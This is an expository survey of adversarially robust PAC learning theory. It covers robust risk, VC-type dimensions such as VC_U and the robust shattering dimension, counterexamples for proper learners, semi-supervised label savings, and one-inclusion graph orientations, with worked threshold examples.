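# Which hypothesis classes can be learned robustly: exact combinatorial characterizations of adversarially robust PAC learning

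## Robust PAC learning and the question of characterizing it

Adversarially robust PAC learning is a part of statistical learning theory concerned with classification rules that are learned from labelled examples and must stay correct when an adversary alters the inputs after training. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": with high probability over the training examples, the learned rule should err on only a small fraction of new ones. The PAC framework goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes its aim as reliable generalisation to the inputs a learner is likely to meet.

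Robust PAC learning was motivated by adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately to make an otherwise accurate classifier fail. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, mentions imperceptible noise that fools image recognition systems and small stickers on traffic signs that fool self-driving cars. Engineers have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks later broke many of the heuristic ones (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*). Theorists therefore start with the more basic question of whether any learning method can succeed, given a family of classification rules and a description of what the adversary may do, and how many examples it needs.

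### Instances, labels and perturbations

An instance x is a possible input, such as an image or a point on the line, and X is the set of all instances. Each instance has a label y, either +1 or −1. A predictor is a function that assigns a label to each instance. The hypothesis class H is a set of predictors fixed in advance, such as all neural networks with a given architecture, and serves as the benchmark for the learner. The learner receives n examples (x, y), drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution D, and outputs a predictor.

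The perturbation map U describes the adversary. It assigns to each instance x a set U(x) of inputs that the adversary may substitute for x at test time. For images, U(x) is often the set of all images in which each pixel value differs from that of x by at most some small amount γ. The theory allows U(x) to be any nonempty set, and the instance space X need not have a notion of distance. In the standard setting, the learner knows U.

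The training examples arrive unaltered, and the adversary acts only afterwards. At that point the predictor receives some z from U(x) in place of x, while the correct answer remains the label y of the original instance. The robust risk of a predictor h is the probability that the adversary can cause a mistake:

R_U(h; D) = the probability, over a random example (x, y) from D, that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y.

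If h mislabels any point in U(x), the whole example counts as an error, even if h labels x itself correctly. When U(x) contains only x, the adversary cannot change x, so robust risk is the ordinary probability of a wrong label.

A threshold classifier on the line shows the difference. Let h_t assign +1 to every point at or above t and −1 to every point below it. Suppose that x is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, that the correct label is +1 exactly when x ≥ 0.5, and that the adversary can move a point by at most 0.1, so that U(x) = [x − 0.1, x + 0.1]. The classifier h_0.5 has ordinary risk zero. Its robust risk is another matter:

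- An example with x ≥ 0.5 has label +1. The adversary succeeds if it can push the point below 0.5, which it can do when x < 0.6.
- An example with x < 0.5 has label −1. The adversary succeeds if it can push the point up to 0.5 or beyond, which it can do when x ≥ 0.4.

The vulnerable points lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the robust risk is 0.2. Moving the threshold does not reduce it. At t = 0.55, for instance, the vulnerable points lie between 0.45 and 0.65, and the risk is again 0.2. No predictor can do better on this distribution, because whenever a positive and a negative instance lie within 0.2 of each other, some point z belongs to both perturbation sets, and any label the predictor gives z is wrong for one of the two instances.

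Now suppose x is uniform on the two intervals from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 1, with labels −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Any threshold above 0.4 and up to 0.6 now has robust risk zero. A threshold at 0.35 still classifies every unaltered point correctly, but the adversary can push the negative points between 0.25 and 0.3 across it. Those points make up one twelfth of the distribution, so the robust risk is one twelfth.

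### What counts as learning

The second distribution is robustly realizable with respect to thresholds, because some threshold has robust risk zero on it. In the realizable setting, the learner may assume only that D is robustly realizable with respect to the hypothesis class. Given an error level ε and a failure probability δ, the learner must output a predictor with robust risk at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training examples.

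The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which some learner can do this for every robustly realizable distribution, or infinity if no finite number is enough. A class H is robustly learnable with respect to U when its sample complexity is finite for every ε and δ between 0 and 1.

Agnostic learning drops the assumption that some hypothesis in H is perfect. The learner must instead come within ε of the smallest robust risk achievable in H. On the first distribution above, where the best threshold has robust risk 0.2, an agnostic learner with ε = 0.05 succeeds if its robust risk is at most 0.25. Agnostic learning needs at least as many examples as realizable learning, because an agnostic learner must also succeed on every robustly realizable distribution.

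In both settings the guarantee is worst-case, meaning it has to hold for all distributions. Montasser cites a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that shows a gap on particular distributions, mixtures of two Gaussians in p dimensions. A constant number of examples is enough for ordinary learning there, while robust learning needs at least on the order of √p / log p. Ordinary and robust learning could still need equally many examples in the worst case, because ordinary learning may already need that many on other distributions.

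The definitions also do not specify the form of the learner's output. A proper learner always outputs a member of H. An improper learner may output any predictor, typically a majority vote, but it is still compared with the best member of H. For example, if H is the class of intervals, each hypothesis labels one interval +1 and everything else −1. A majority vote over [0, 1], [2, 3] and [0, 3] assigns +1 to points in at least two of them, so it labels [0, 1] and [2, 3] +1 but not the gap between them. The points labeled +1 do not form an interval, so a learner that outputs this vote is improper.

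The most natural proper learner is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which picks a hypothesis in H with the fewest robust errors on the training sample. A hypothesis makes a robust error on (x, y) if it mislabels at least one point of U(x). If the training points 0.1 and 0.3 have label −1, 0.7 and 0.9 have label +1, and the adversary can again move points by up to 0.1, then RERM must return a threshold above 0.4 and up to 0.6. Ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM), which counts only errors on the unaltered points, may return any threshold above 0.3 and up to 0.7. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that RERM is also the usual mathematical model of adversarial training, the practical method of fitting a model to its training examples together with altered versions of them. They judge that adversarial training has had more practical success than any other defence.

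### VC dimension and the classical theorem

Without an adversary, a single number determines which hypothesis classes a computer can learn from examples. This number is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who introduced it.

A hypothesis class shatters a set of k points if its hypotheses produce all 2^k possible labellings of those points. The VC dimension d of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size.

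Thresholds have VC dimension 1. A single point can receive either label, depending on which side of it the threshold falls. For two points a < b, no threshold gives +1 to a and −1 to b, so the class shatters no pair. On n distinct points, thresholds produce only n + 1 of the 2^n possible labellings.

By the classical theorem, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. ERM learns every such class with a near-optimal number of examples. Neither direction's proof carries over directly to robust learning.

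In the realizable setting, a hypothesis with risk above ε has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn) of making no mistake on n independent examples. For a finite class H, the chance that any such hypothesis makes no mistake on the sample is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εn), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. This bound falls to δ once n reaches (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε. With a thousand hypotheses, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 991 examples suffice. For an infinite class, the proof counts distinct labellings of the sample points instead of hypotheses. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, a class of VC dimension d ≥ 1 produces at most (en/d)^d labellings on n ≥ d points, which is polynomial in n. The proof for infinite classes compares the training sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, so that only the labellings on these 2n points matter. The exponential decay then outweighs the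 polynomial count.

For the converse, suppose H shatters some set of 2n points. Let D be uniform on that set, and choose the labels by fair coin flips. H shatters the set, so for each outcome of the flips some hypothesis in H matches the labels, and the problem is realizable. A learner with n examples has seen at most half of the points and can only guess on the others, so its expected error is at least 1/4. If H shatters arbitrarily large sets, this happens for every n, and no number of examples is enough.

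The optimal sample size is of order (d + log(1/δ)) / ε in the realizable setting and (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² in the agnostic setting. In the realizable setting, ERM can need more examples than this by a logarithmic factor. In 2016, Steve Hanneke gave the first learner that avoids this factor for every class.

This argument depends only on the labels of single points. Robust risk depends on labels across whole sets U(x), which may be infinite and may overlap, so neither direction of the argument carries over to robust learning without further work.

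### What a characterization must deliver

Like the VC dimension in standard PAC learning, a robust counterpart should be finite exactly when robust learning is possible, and it should determine the number of examples needed up to constant or logarithmic factors.

These two conditions are not quite enough, because the sample complexity itself, at some fixed ε and δ, seems to qualify but explains nothing. A useful dimension is also combinatorial, meaning that its definition refers to points, perturbation sets and hypotheses, but not to learners or distributions. For example, to prove that the VC dimension of a class is at least k, one need only exhibit k points and the 2^k hypotheses that label them in every way.

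Several branches of learning theory have a dimension that characterizes learnability. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) mentions several, including the Littlestone dimension for online learning, where examples arrive one at a time and the learner must predict each label before seeing it. The paper also cites a 2019 result by Ben-David and colleagues, who exhibited a statistical learning problem that no VC-like dimension can characterize, so it was not obvious that robust learning would have such a dimension.

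Unlike ordinary learning, which involves only H, robust learning involves both H and U, so we must also choose between two different questions.

The uniform question is how many examples suffice to learn a fixed class H robustly, whatever the perturbation map U. The answer can depend on properties of H, such as its VC dimension, but not on U. It must be at least the number needed for ordinary PAC learning, because robust and ordinary learning coincide when U(x) = {x}.

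The fixed-pair question is how many examples a given class H needs against a given adversary U. Here the classical sample complexity is no longer a lower bound. Consider thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1. If U(x) = {x}, the learner must locate the threshold, which takes on the order of 1/ε examples at a fixed confidence level. If U(x) is the entire interval for every x, a hypothesis can have robust risk zero only if it gives all points the same label. In the realizable setting, a single example is then enough to determine that label. The more powerful adversary makes the same class easier to learn because it rules out nearly every distribution that the learner would otherwise have to handle.

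An answer to the uniform question is thus an upper bound for each pair, but it can be far too high for some pairs. A class may be learnable against a particular adversary even when no number of examples suffices uniformly.

The uniform question was open until 2026, when two results showed that the classical sample sizes suffice for every U, up to constant factors. Montasser (2026) proved this for the realizable setting in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri proved it for both settings. The fixed-pair question has had an exact answer since 2022, when Montasser and colleagues defined a dimension written 𝔇_U(H). The definition is unwieldy because it involves every way of directing the edges of graphs whose vertices are entire datasets, and they expected simpler equivalents to exist. In *Robust Online Learning*, Ashkezari (2026) found a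 dimension for the online version and described it as "rather simple" in contrast to the PAC one.

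## Why VC dimension and its first robust variants do not suffice

The dimension 𝔇_U(H) is unwieldy, and there are several simpler candidates for the robust counterpart of the VC dimension, including the VC dimension itself. A candidate must meet two conditions for every hypothesis class H and perturbation map U. It must be sufficient, meaning that H is robustly learnable with respect to U whenever the candidate is finite, and necessary, meaning that the candidate is finite whenever H is robustly learnable with respect to U. Three of the four candidates below do not meet one of these conditions. The fourth is necessary, but it is not known whether it is sufficient.

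### VC dimension

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that an improper learner can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension under any perturbation map. However, their bound on the number of examples can be exponential in the VC dimension.

Finite VC dimension is not necessary for robust learning. Montasser and colleagues (2022) give two examples of classes that have infinite VC dimension but are easy to learn robustly.

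Suppose X is an infinite set, H contains every function from X to {+1, −1}, and U(x) = X for every x. H shatters every finite set, so its VC dimension is infinite. But the adversary can replace any point with any other, so, as with thresholds against the same adversary, only the two constant hypotheses can have robust risk below 1. In the realizable setting, one training example shows which is correct. In the agnostic setting, the learner only needs to estimate which label is more common, which takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples.

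The other example is closer to practice. Instances have infinitely many numerical features, and H consists of the homogeneous halfspaces, which output the sign of a weighted sum of the features. The adversary may change all features arbitrarily except the first d. The VC dimension is again infinite. However, if a hypothesis puts any weight on a feature that the adversary controls, the adversary can move that feature far enough to give the sum either sign, so the hypothesis errs on every example. The useful hypotheses therefore put weight only on the first d features. The adversary cannot change their output, so their robust risk equals their ordinary risk. The learner can discard the other features and learn a halfspace in d dimensions, which takes O(d) examples at a fixed error and confidence level.

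In both cases the adversary makes most of the class useless. The VC dimension does not depend on U, so it still counts the useless hypotheses.

### The robust-loss class

One way to account for U is to record where each hypothesis makes robust errors. Each h in H gives a function on labelled examples that equals 1 at (x, y) if h mislabels some point of U(x), and 0 otherwise. These functions form the robust-loss class, whose VC dimension is the largest k for which the hypotheses in H produce all 2^k patterns of robust error and correctness on some k labelled examples. When U(x) = {x} for every x, this is the ordinary VC dimension of H.

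Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, call this number the adversarial VC-dimension and show that it is sufficient. If it equals v, then RERM learns in the agnostic setting from at most

C · (v log(v/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples, where C is a universal constant. The classical proof carries over because a robust error is simply an event that either happens or does not happen on each example. With enough examples, the fraction of robust errors on the sample is close to the robust risk for all hypotheses in H at once, so a hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample is nearly the best in the class. This property is known as uniform convergence.

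The VC dimension of the robust-loss class also works on the examples where the VC dimension of H fails. When H contains all functions and U(x) = X, the robust-loss class has VC dimension 1. Cullina and colleagues calculated its VC dimension for halfspaces in p dimensions, not necessarily homogeneous, when the adversary can add any vector from a closed, convex set that is symmetric about the origin. It is exactly p + 1 minus the dimension of the largest linear subspace inside that set. If the adversary can make only bounded changes, that subspace is just the origin, so the result is p + 1, the same as the VC dimension of the halfspaces themselves. If the adversary can freely change all but d features, the subspace has dimension p − d, so the result is d + 1, however large p is.

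But the dimension of the robust-loss class can also be much larger than the VC dimension. Cullina and colleagues give an example on the integer grid with k coordinates. Each hypothesis assigns +1 to a single grid point and −1 to all others, and the adversary can change each coordinate by at most 1. The VC dimension is 1, because no hypothesis assigns +1 to two points. For k = 2, consider the instances (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both with label −1. A hypothesis makes a robust error on an instance if its single positive point is within the adversary's reach:

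| Positive point | Robust error on (−1, 1) | Robust error on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | yes |
| (0, 1) | yes | no |
| (1, 0) | no | yes |
| (1, 1) | no | no |

All four patterns occur, so the robust-loss class has VC dimension at least 2. The same construction with k coordinates gives at least k.

### A class that no proper learner can learn

A large robust-loss dimension removes the guarantee for RERM, but a different learner may still learn the class robustly. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that the robust-loss dimension can be infinite even when the VC dimension is at most 1, using a class that no proper learner can learn robustly.

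The construction starts with m instances x_1, …, x_m whose perturbation sets U(x_1), …, U(x_m) are disjoint balls. For each string b of m bits, a hypothesis h_b assigns −1 to one point in U(x_i) for every i where the i-th bit of b is 1, and +1 to all other points. These points are chosen so that no other hypothesis assigns −1 to them. Shattering two points p and q requires two hypotheses that assign −1 to p, one that assigns −1 to q and one that assigns +1 to q. Here at most one hypothesis assigns −1 to p, so the VC dimension is at most 1. Yet h_b makes a robust error on (x_i, +1) exactly when the i-th bit of b is 1, so all 2^m error patterns occur on these m examples.

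To defeat proper learners, the construction uses 3m instances instead of m and keeps only the hypotheses whose strings contain exactly m ones. Each of these hypotheses is robustly correct on 2m of the examples (x_i, +1) and wrong on the other m. The distribution is uniform over 2m of the examples, chosen at random and unknown to the learner. Some hypothesis in the class has zero robust risk on this distribution.

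Suppose a proper learner has seen m distinct examples. It must output a hypothesis that errs on m of the 3m examples. It can avoid errors on the examples it has seen, but half of the 2m unseen examples belong to the distribution, and it cannot tell which half. On average, its hypothesis errs on m/2 of the 2m examples in the distribution, for a robust risk of 1/4. Repeated examples give the learner less information and so raise the average risk. For some choice of the distribution, the robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

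This construction defeats proper learners at one sample size m. To defeat them at every sample size, Montasser and colleagues combine the classes for all m and adjust the hypotheses so that those built for one m err on the instances for every other m. The combined class still has VC dimension at most 1, but its robust-loss class has infinite VC dimension.

An improper learner can robustly learn this class simply by always predicting +1. Each hypothesis assigns −1 to only countably many points, while a ball in Euclidean space contains uncountably many, so no hypothesis assigns −1 to a whole perturbation set. Every robustly realizable distribution therefore has only +1 labels, and the constant +1 predictor has robust risk zero. A proper learner cannot output this predictor because the class does not contain it.

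The construction needs large perturbation sets U(x), since each must contain a reserved point for every hypothesis that errs there. If every U(x) has at most k points, proper learning can still require a number of examples that grows with log k. Improper learners can learn from a number of examples that depends on the VC dimension but not on k.

### Shattering whole perturbation sets

The robust-loss dimension is too large for this class because the robust loss is the same whether a hypothesis errs at one point of U(x) or at all of them. When h_b errs on (x_i, +1), it mislabels only one point of U(x_i). No hypothesis in the class labels all of U(x_i) as −1, so the learner always knows the correct label.

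A stricter count uses only hypotheses that are constant on each perturbation set. H shatters the perturbation sets of x_1, …, x_k if, for every choice of labels y_1, …, y_k, some h in H assigns y_i to every point of U(x_i), for all i. Montasser and colleagues introduced the largest such k as a dimension in 2019, and Attias, Hanneke and Mansour write it as VC_U(H) in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (2022).

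When the hypotheses are halfspaces and the perturbation sets are Euclidean balls of radius γ, VC_U measures shattering with a margin, meaning that each instance must lie at least γ from the decision boundary. If the instances lie in a ball of radius 1 in a space of very high dimension, VC_U is about 1/γ². For γ = 0.1, VC_U is about 100, even if the instances have a million features and the ordinary VC dimension is a million or more.

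Finite VC_U is necessary for robust learning. If H shatters the perturbation sets of 2n instances, we can label the instances by coin flips, as in the classical lower bound, and any learner with n examples then has expected robust risk at least 1/4.

It is not sufficient. The counterexample from 2019 uses pairs of balls that touch at one point, and it works even on the real line. Let the perturbation set of x be U(x) = [x − 1, x + 1]. The perturbation sets of 0 and 2 meet only at 1, those of 10 and 12 only at 11, those of 20 and 22 only at 21, and so on. Apart from these meeting points, every hypothesis labels the left interval in each pair +1, the right interval −1, and everything outside the intervals +1. H contains one hypothesis for every way of labelling the meeting points.

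Here VC_U is 0. To shatter even one perturbation set, H would need one hypothesis that assigns +1 to the whole interval and another that assigns −1 to it. Only the right intervals, such as [1, 3], can be labeled entirely −1, and no hypothesis in H labels any of them entirely +1.

Still, no learner can learn this class robustly. Take 2n of the pairs, and for each pair flip a coin to decide whether the distribution contains the left instance with label +1 or the right instance with label −1. In the first pair, for example, the distribution contains either (0, +1) or (2, −1). In each case, some hypothesis has robust risk zero, but the correct label for the point 1 is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The learner has to guess the labels of the meeting points in the pairs it has not seen, so the coin-flip argument again gives an expected robust risk of at least 1/4 after n examples, for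 every n.

### The robust shattering dimension

In the interval example, all hypotheses agree on the label of every unaltered instance. Learning is still difficult because the learner must label the point 1 without knowing whether it came from 0 or 2. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues therefore defined a weaker form of shattering, in which a perturbed point can come from a different instance for each label.

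H robustly shatters the points z_1, …, z_k if there are instances x_1⁺, x_1⁻, …, x_k⁺, x_k⁻ with the following properties:

- Each z_i belongs to both U(x_i⁺) and U(x_i⁻).
- For every choice of labels y_1, …, y_k, some h in H satisfies a condition for each i. If y_i = +1, then h assigns +1 to every point of U(x_i⁺). If y_i = −1, then h assigns −1 to every point of U(x_i⁻).

The robust shattering dimension, dim_U(H), is the largest k for which H robustly shatters some k points, or infinity if there is no largest k.

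In the interval example, H robustly shatters the two points 1 and 11. Take 0 and 2 as the instances for the point 1, and 10 and 12 as the instances for the point 11. The four labellings make these demands on a hypothesis:

| Labels of 1 and 11 | What the hypothesis must do |
|---|---|
| +1, +1 | assign +1 to [−1, 1] and to [9, 11] |
| +1, −1 | assign +1 to [−1, 1] and −1 to [11, 13] |
| −1, +1 | assign −1 to [1, 3] and +1 to [9, 11] |
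| −1, −1 | assign −1 to [1, 3] and to [11, 13] |

H contains a hypothesis for each row. The same works for any number of meeting points, so dim_U(H) is infinite although VC_U(H) is 0.

The three dimensions satisfy VC_U(H) ≤ dim_U(H) ≤ VC(H), where VC(H) is the ordinary VC dimension. For the left inequality, suppose H shatters the perturbation sets of x_1, …, x_k. Then setting x_i⁺ = x_i⁻ = x_i and taking any z_i in U(x_i) satisfies the conditions for robust shattering. For the right inequality, suppose H robustly shatters z_1, …, z_k. For any labels y_1, …, y_k, some hypothesis in H assigns each y_i to a whole perturbation set containing z_i, and so to z_i itself. H therefore shatters z_1, …, z_k in the ordinary sense.

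The robust shattering dimension is also at most the VC dimension of the robust-loss class. On the examples (x_i⁺, +1), the hypothesis for a labelling y is robustly correct when y_i = +1. When y_i = −1, it makes a robust error because it assigns −1 to z_i, which lies in U(x_i⁺), so all error patterns occur.

dim_U gives sensible values on the earlier examples. It is 1 when H contains all functions and U(x) = X, d for homogeneous halfspaces with d protected features, and at most 1 for the class that proper learners cannot robustly learn.

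Finite dim_U is necessary for robust learning. Montasser and colleagues proved that learning takes at least on the order of (dim_U(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε examples in the realizable setting, and (dim_U(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε² in the agnostic setting. The realizable proof refines the coin-flip argument. Suppose H robustly shatters k points, and choose each label y_i by a coin flip. The distribution puts probability 1 − 8ε on one pair and spreads the remaining 8ε evenly over the other k − 1 pairs. From each pair it uses the instance that matches y_i. A learner that has seen at most half of these rare pairs guesses on the rest, so its expected robust risk is at least

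(k − 1)/2 · 8ε/(k − 1) · 1/2 = 2ε.

A sample of n examples contains about 8εn rare ones, so the learner needs at least on the order of k/ε examples to see more than half of the pairs.

Whether finite dim_U is also sufficient is unresolved; in 2022 Montasser and colleagues conjectured that it is not.

### Labelled and unlabelled examples

Although VC_U does not determine robust learnability, Attias and colleagues found that it governs how many labels a robust learner needs in realizable semi-supervised learning when unlabelled examples are plentiful. In semi-supervised learning, the learner receives both labelled and unlabelled examples from the same distribution.

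Unlabelled examples help with the intervals because they supply the information the learner lacks, namely which instances occur. All hypotheses label the instance 0 as +1, so a learner that sees 0 without its label knows that the label is +1 and that the point 1 must therefore also get +1.

For the general case, Attias and colleagues replace each hypothesis h with a partial function. At each instance x, this function keeps the label h(x) if h is constant on U(x), and is undefined otherwise. An undefined value counts as a mistake. The VC dimension of the new class is VC_U(H), and earlier work by Alon and colleagues on partial functions shows how to learn it. However, this guarantees few errors only on unaltered instances, so the algorithm needs further steps:

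1. Use the labelled examples to learn a predictor h_1 with ordinary risk at most ε/3.
2. Use h_1 to label the unlabelled examples.
3. Run a robust agnostic learner on the newly labelled examples, and output its predictor h_2.

A hypothesis in H with robust risk zero on the true distribution can make robust errors on the newly labelled data only where h_1 gave a wrong label, so its robust risk on this data is at most ε/3. The agnostic learner comes within ε/3 of that, so its output h_2 has robust risk at most 2ε/3 on the same data. The labels from h_1 differ from the true labels with probability at most ε/3, so the robust risk of h_2 on the true distribution is at most ε.

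The learner uses on the order of (VC_U(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better even with unlimited unlabelled data. The unlabelled sample must be about as large as the labelled sample a robust learner would need without unlabelled data. The total number of examples, labelled and unlabelled, must still be at least on the order of dim_U(H)/ε.

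Attias and colleagues also show that dim_U can exceed VC_U by any amount, even infinitely, so the saving in labels can be arbitrarily large. For example, with n pairs of touching intervals, VC_U is 0 and dim_U is n. A learner without unlabelled data then needs at least on the order of n labelled examples, while the number the semi-supervised learner needs at a fixed error and confidence level doesn't grow with n. Ordinary PAC learning has no comparable worst-case gap between the two kinds of learner.

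The saving in labels is smaller in the agnostic setting. If the best robust risk in H is η, the algorithm guarantees robust risk at most 3η + ε with a number of labels that depends on VC_U. To guarantee η + ε, a learner needs at least on the order of dim_U(H)/ε² labels, even if it is given the exact distribution of the unlabelled instances.

The table lists the four candidates for ordinary robust learning, where every training example has a label.

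| Candidate | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension of H | No | Yes | All functions with U(x) = X, and halfspaces with d protected features, are learnable with infinite VC dimension |
| VC dimension of the robust-loss class | No | Yes | The class that defeats proper learners has VC dimension at most 1 and an infinite robust-loss dimension |
| Robust shattering dimension, dim_U(H) | Yes | Unresolved | Learning takes at least on the order of dim_U(H)/ε examples |
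| VC_U(H) | Yes | No | The class on touching intervals has VC_U = 0 and is not learnable |

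## The classical one-inclusion graph and why perturbations defeat it

The candidates above all count shattered points. The exact characterization of 2022 instead uses a graph adapted from the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) introduced in *Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points*. The original graph applies to learning without an adversary and reduces the learner's task to choosing a direction for each edge.

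Haussler and colleagues worked in the prediction model of learning, where the learner receives n − 1 labelled examples and must predict the label of one further instance, the test point. The setting is realizable, and all n examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. They measured success by the probability of a wrong prediction in the worst case over distributions. Since the training examples are random too, this probability is the learner's expected risk.

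Usually several hypotheses fit the n − 1 training examples, and they may disagree about the test point. ERM may pick any of them, and its standard error bound is of order (d/n) log(n/d), where d is the VC dimension. Haussler and colleagues removed the logarithm by using the structure of the class to choose between the conflicting predictions (explained in *Shifting*, Rubinstein, Bartlett and Rubinstein, 2008).

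### From labellings to predictions

Fix n points x_1, …, x_n. The vertices of the one-inclusion graph are the labellings (h(x_1), …, h(x_n)) that hypotheses in H produce on these points. An edge joins two labellings if they differ at exactly one point.

For thresholds on three points a < b < c, the graph has four vertices: (+, +, +), (−, +, +), (−, −, +) and (−, −, −). Consecutive vertices in this list differ at one point and all other pairs differ at two or more, so the graph is a path with three edges. If H shattered the three points, the graph would be a cube with eight vertices and twelve edges.

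Each edge joins two labelings that the learner may have to choose between. Suppose a has label −1, c has label +1, and b is the test point. Both (−, +, +) and (−, −, +) fit these labels, and an edge joins them. An orientation gives every edge a direction, and the learner predicts the test point's label in the labeling the edge points to. If the edge points to (−, +, +), the learner assigns +1 to b.

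The full algorithm has three steps:

1. Build the graph on the n − 1 training points together with the test point, and orient its edges without regard to which of the n points is the test point.
2. Find the vertices that agree with the n − 1 known labels. There are either one or two.
3. If there is one vertex, predict its label for the test point. If there are two, follow the edge between them.

### Leave-one-out error

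The out-degree of a vertex is the number of edges that point away from it. Suppose the true labels of the n points form the vertex v. If the learner predicts the label of x_i from the other n − 1 labels, it errs exactly when v has an edge at x_i that points away from v. The out-degree of v therefore equals the leave-one-out error, the number of points the learner gets wrong when it predicts each label from the others.

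In the threshold example, let all three edges point towards (+, +, +). The learner then predicts +1 whenever the known labels allow both +1 and −1.

| True labels of a, b, c | Outgoing edge | Point that the learner gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +) | none | none |
| (−, +, +) | to (+, +, +) | a |
| (−, −, +) | to (−, +, +) | b |
| (−, −, −) | to (−, −, +) | c |

No vertex has out-degree above 1, so the learner gets at most one of the three points wrong. If both edges at (−, +, +) instead pointed away from it, the learner would get both a and b wrong when those are the true labels.

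Leave-one-out error bounds expected risk because independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, meaning they are equally likely to arrive in any order. Drawing n − 1 training examples and then a test example is therefore equivalent to drawing n examples and hiding one at random. Once the n examples are fixed, the chance of a mistake is the out-degree of the true labelling divided by n. If every out-degree is at most k, the expected risk is at most k/n. With 99 training examples, the threshold learner errs on the test point with probability at most 1/100.

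This argument depends on the class only through the out-degree. It also works with more than two labels, as Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022) show in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*.

### Why out-degree d is always possible

Haussler and colleagues proved that every one-inclusion graph of a class with VC dimension d can be oriented so that every out-degree is at most d. The expected risk is therefore at most d/n. The main step is to show that the graph has at most d times as many edges as vertices.

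One proof uses shifting. Shifting at x_i changes the label of x_i from +1 to −1 in each labelling that assigns it +1, unless the resulting labelling is already in the set. This preserves the number of labellings, never reduces the number of edges, and never raises the VC dimension. The proof repeats the operation at all points until nothing changes.

In the final set, turning any +1 into −1 gives another labelling in the set. If a labelling has k labels of +1, the set therefore shatters those k points, so k is at most d. Every edge joins a labelling to another with one fewer +1. If we count each edge at the end with more +1s, each labelling accounts for at most d edges, which proves the bound for the shifted graph and hence for the original one. For thresholds on three points, shifting turns the path into a star with (−, −, −) in the centre, joined to the three labellings with a single +1.

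The same bound holds for any part of the graph, because a subset of the labellings cannot have a larger VC dimension. A simple procedure therefore gives out-degree at most 2d. The average degree is at most 2d, so some vertex has at most 2d edges. The procedure directs all of that vertex's edges outwards, deletes the vertex, and repeats on the remaining graph. Haussler and colleagues reached d by solving a network-flow problem that assigns each edge to one of its two ends, with at most d edges per vertex. Each edge then points away from the vertex it is assigned to.

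Rubinstein and colleagues improved the bound slightly by letting the learner choose at random between the ends of an edge. On the threshold path, suitable probabilities reduce the expected number of leave-one-out errors to 3/4 for each of the four labellings, so the chance of a mistake is 1/4 instead of 1/3. For large samples, randomization can improve the bound only a little, because *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) shows that the bound of Haussler and colleagues is optimal up to a factor that tends to 1.

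### An average guarantee

The bound d/n applies to the risk averaged over training samples, whereas PAC learning requires low risk with probability at least 1 − δ. Markov's inequality converts the average bound into a high-probability bound of d/(nδ), which is a hundred times as large when δ = 0.01. In 2004, Manfred Warmuth conjectured that every orientation with out-degree of order d achieves the optimal PAC rate, (d + log(1/δ))/n.

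Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) refuted the conjecture in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*. For many common classes, including intervals and halfspaces in two or more dimensions, they found orientations for which Markov's inequality gives essentially the best possible bound.

Their simplest example uses hypotheses that assign +1 to at most one point. Suppose the distribution is uniform on the points 1, …, 2m, all true labels are −1, and the m training points are distinct. A training set is bad if the sum of its points has a chosen remainder when divided by 2m + 1. The learner assigns +1 to every unseen point after a bad training set, so its risk is 1/2. Otherwise, it assigns −1 to every unseen point and makes no mistakes.

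The orientation still has out-degree at most 1. Removing different points from a set of m + 1 leaves sums with different remainders, so at most one removal produces a bad training set. Yet for a suitable remainder, at least a 1/(2m + 1) fraction of training sets are bad, and the learner's errors are concentrated on these rare sets.

A standard fix splits the sample into about log(1/δ) parts, trains a predictor on each, and selects the best. This gives risk of order (d/n) log(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The weakness therefore affects the number of examples the learner needs but does not prevent learning.

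### What the adversary changes

Suppose the adversary replaces the test instance x with some z in U(x), and the algorithm builds its graph on the training points and z. Montasser and colleagues (2022) point out that this breaks the exchangeability argument. The training points are drawn independently from the distribution, but the adversary chooses z. Leaving out a random training point therefore no longer simulates the test, so a small leave-one-out error no longer implies a small risk.

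Thresholds already show the problem on the earlier uniform distribution over [0, 0.3], labelled −1, and [0.7, 1], labelled +1, with an adversary that moves points by up to 0.1. If every edge is oriented towards the labelling with more +1s, as in the table, the learner assigns +1 to everything above the largest negative training point. Its ordinary expected risk is at most 1/n. But the largest negative training point is at most 0.3, so the adversary can push every instance between 0.2 and 0.3 past it. These instances make up one sixth of the distribution, so the robust risk is at least one sixth for every n, although a threshold at 0.5 has robust risk zero.

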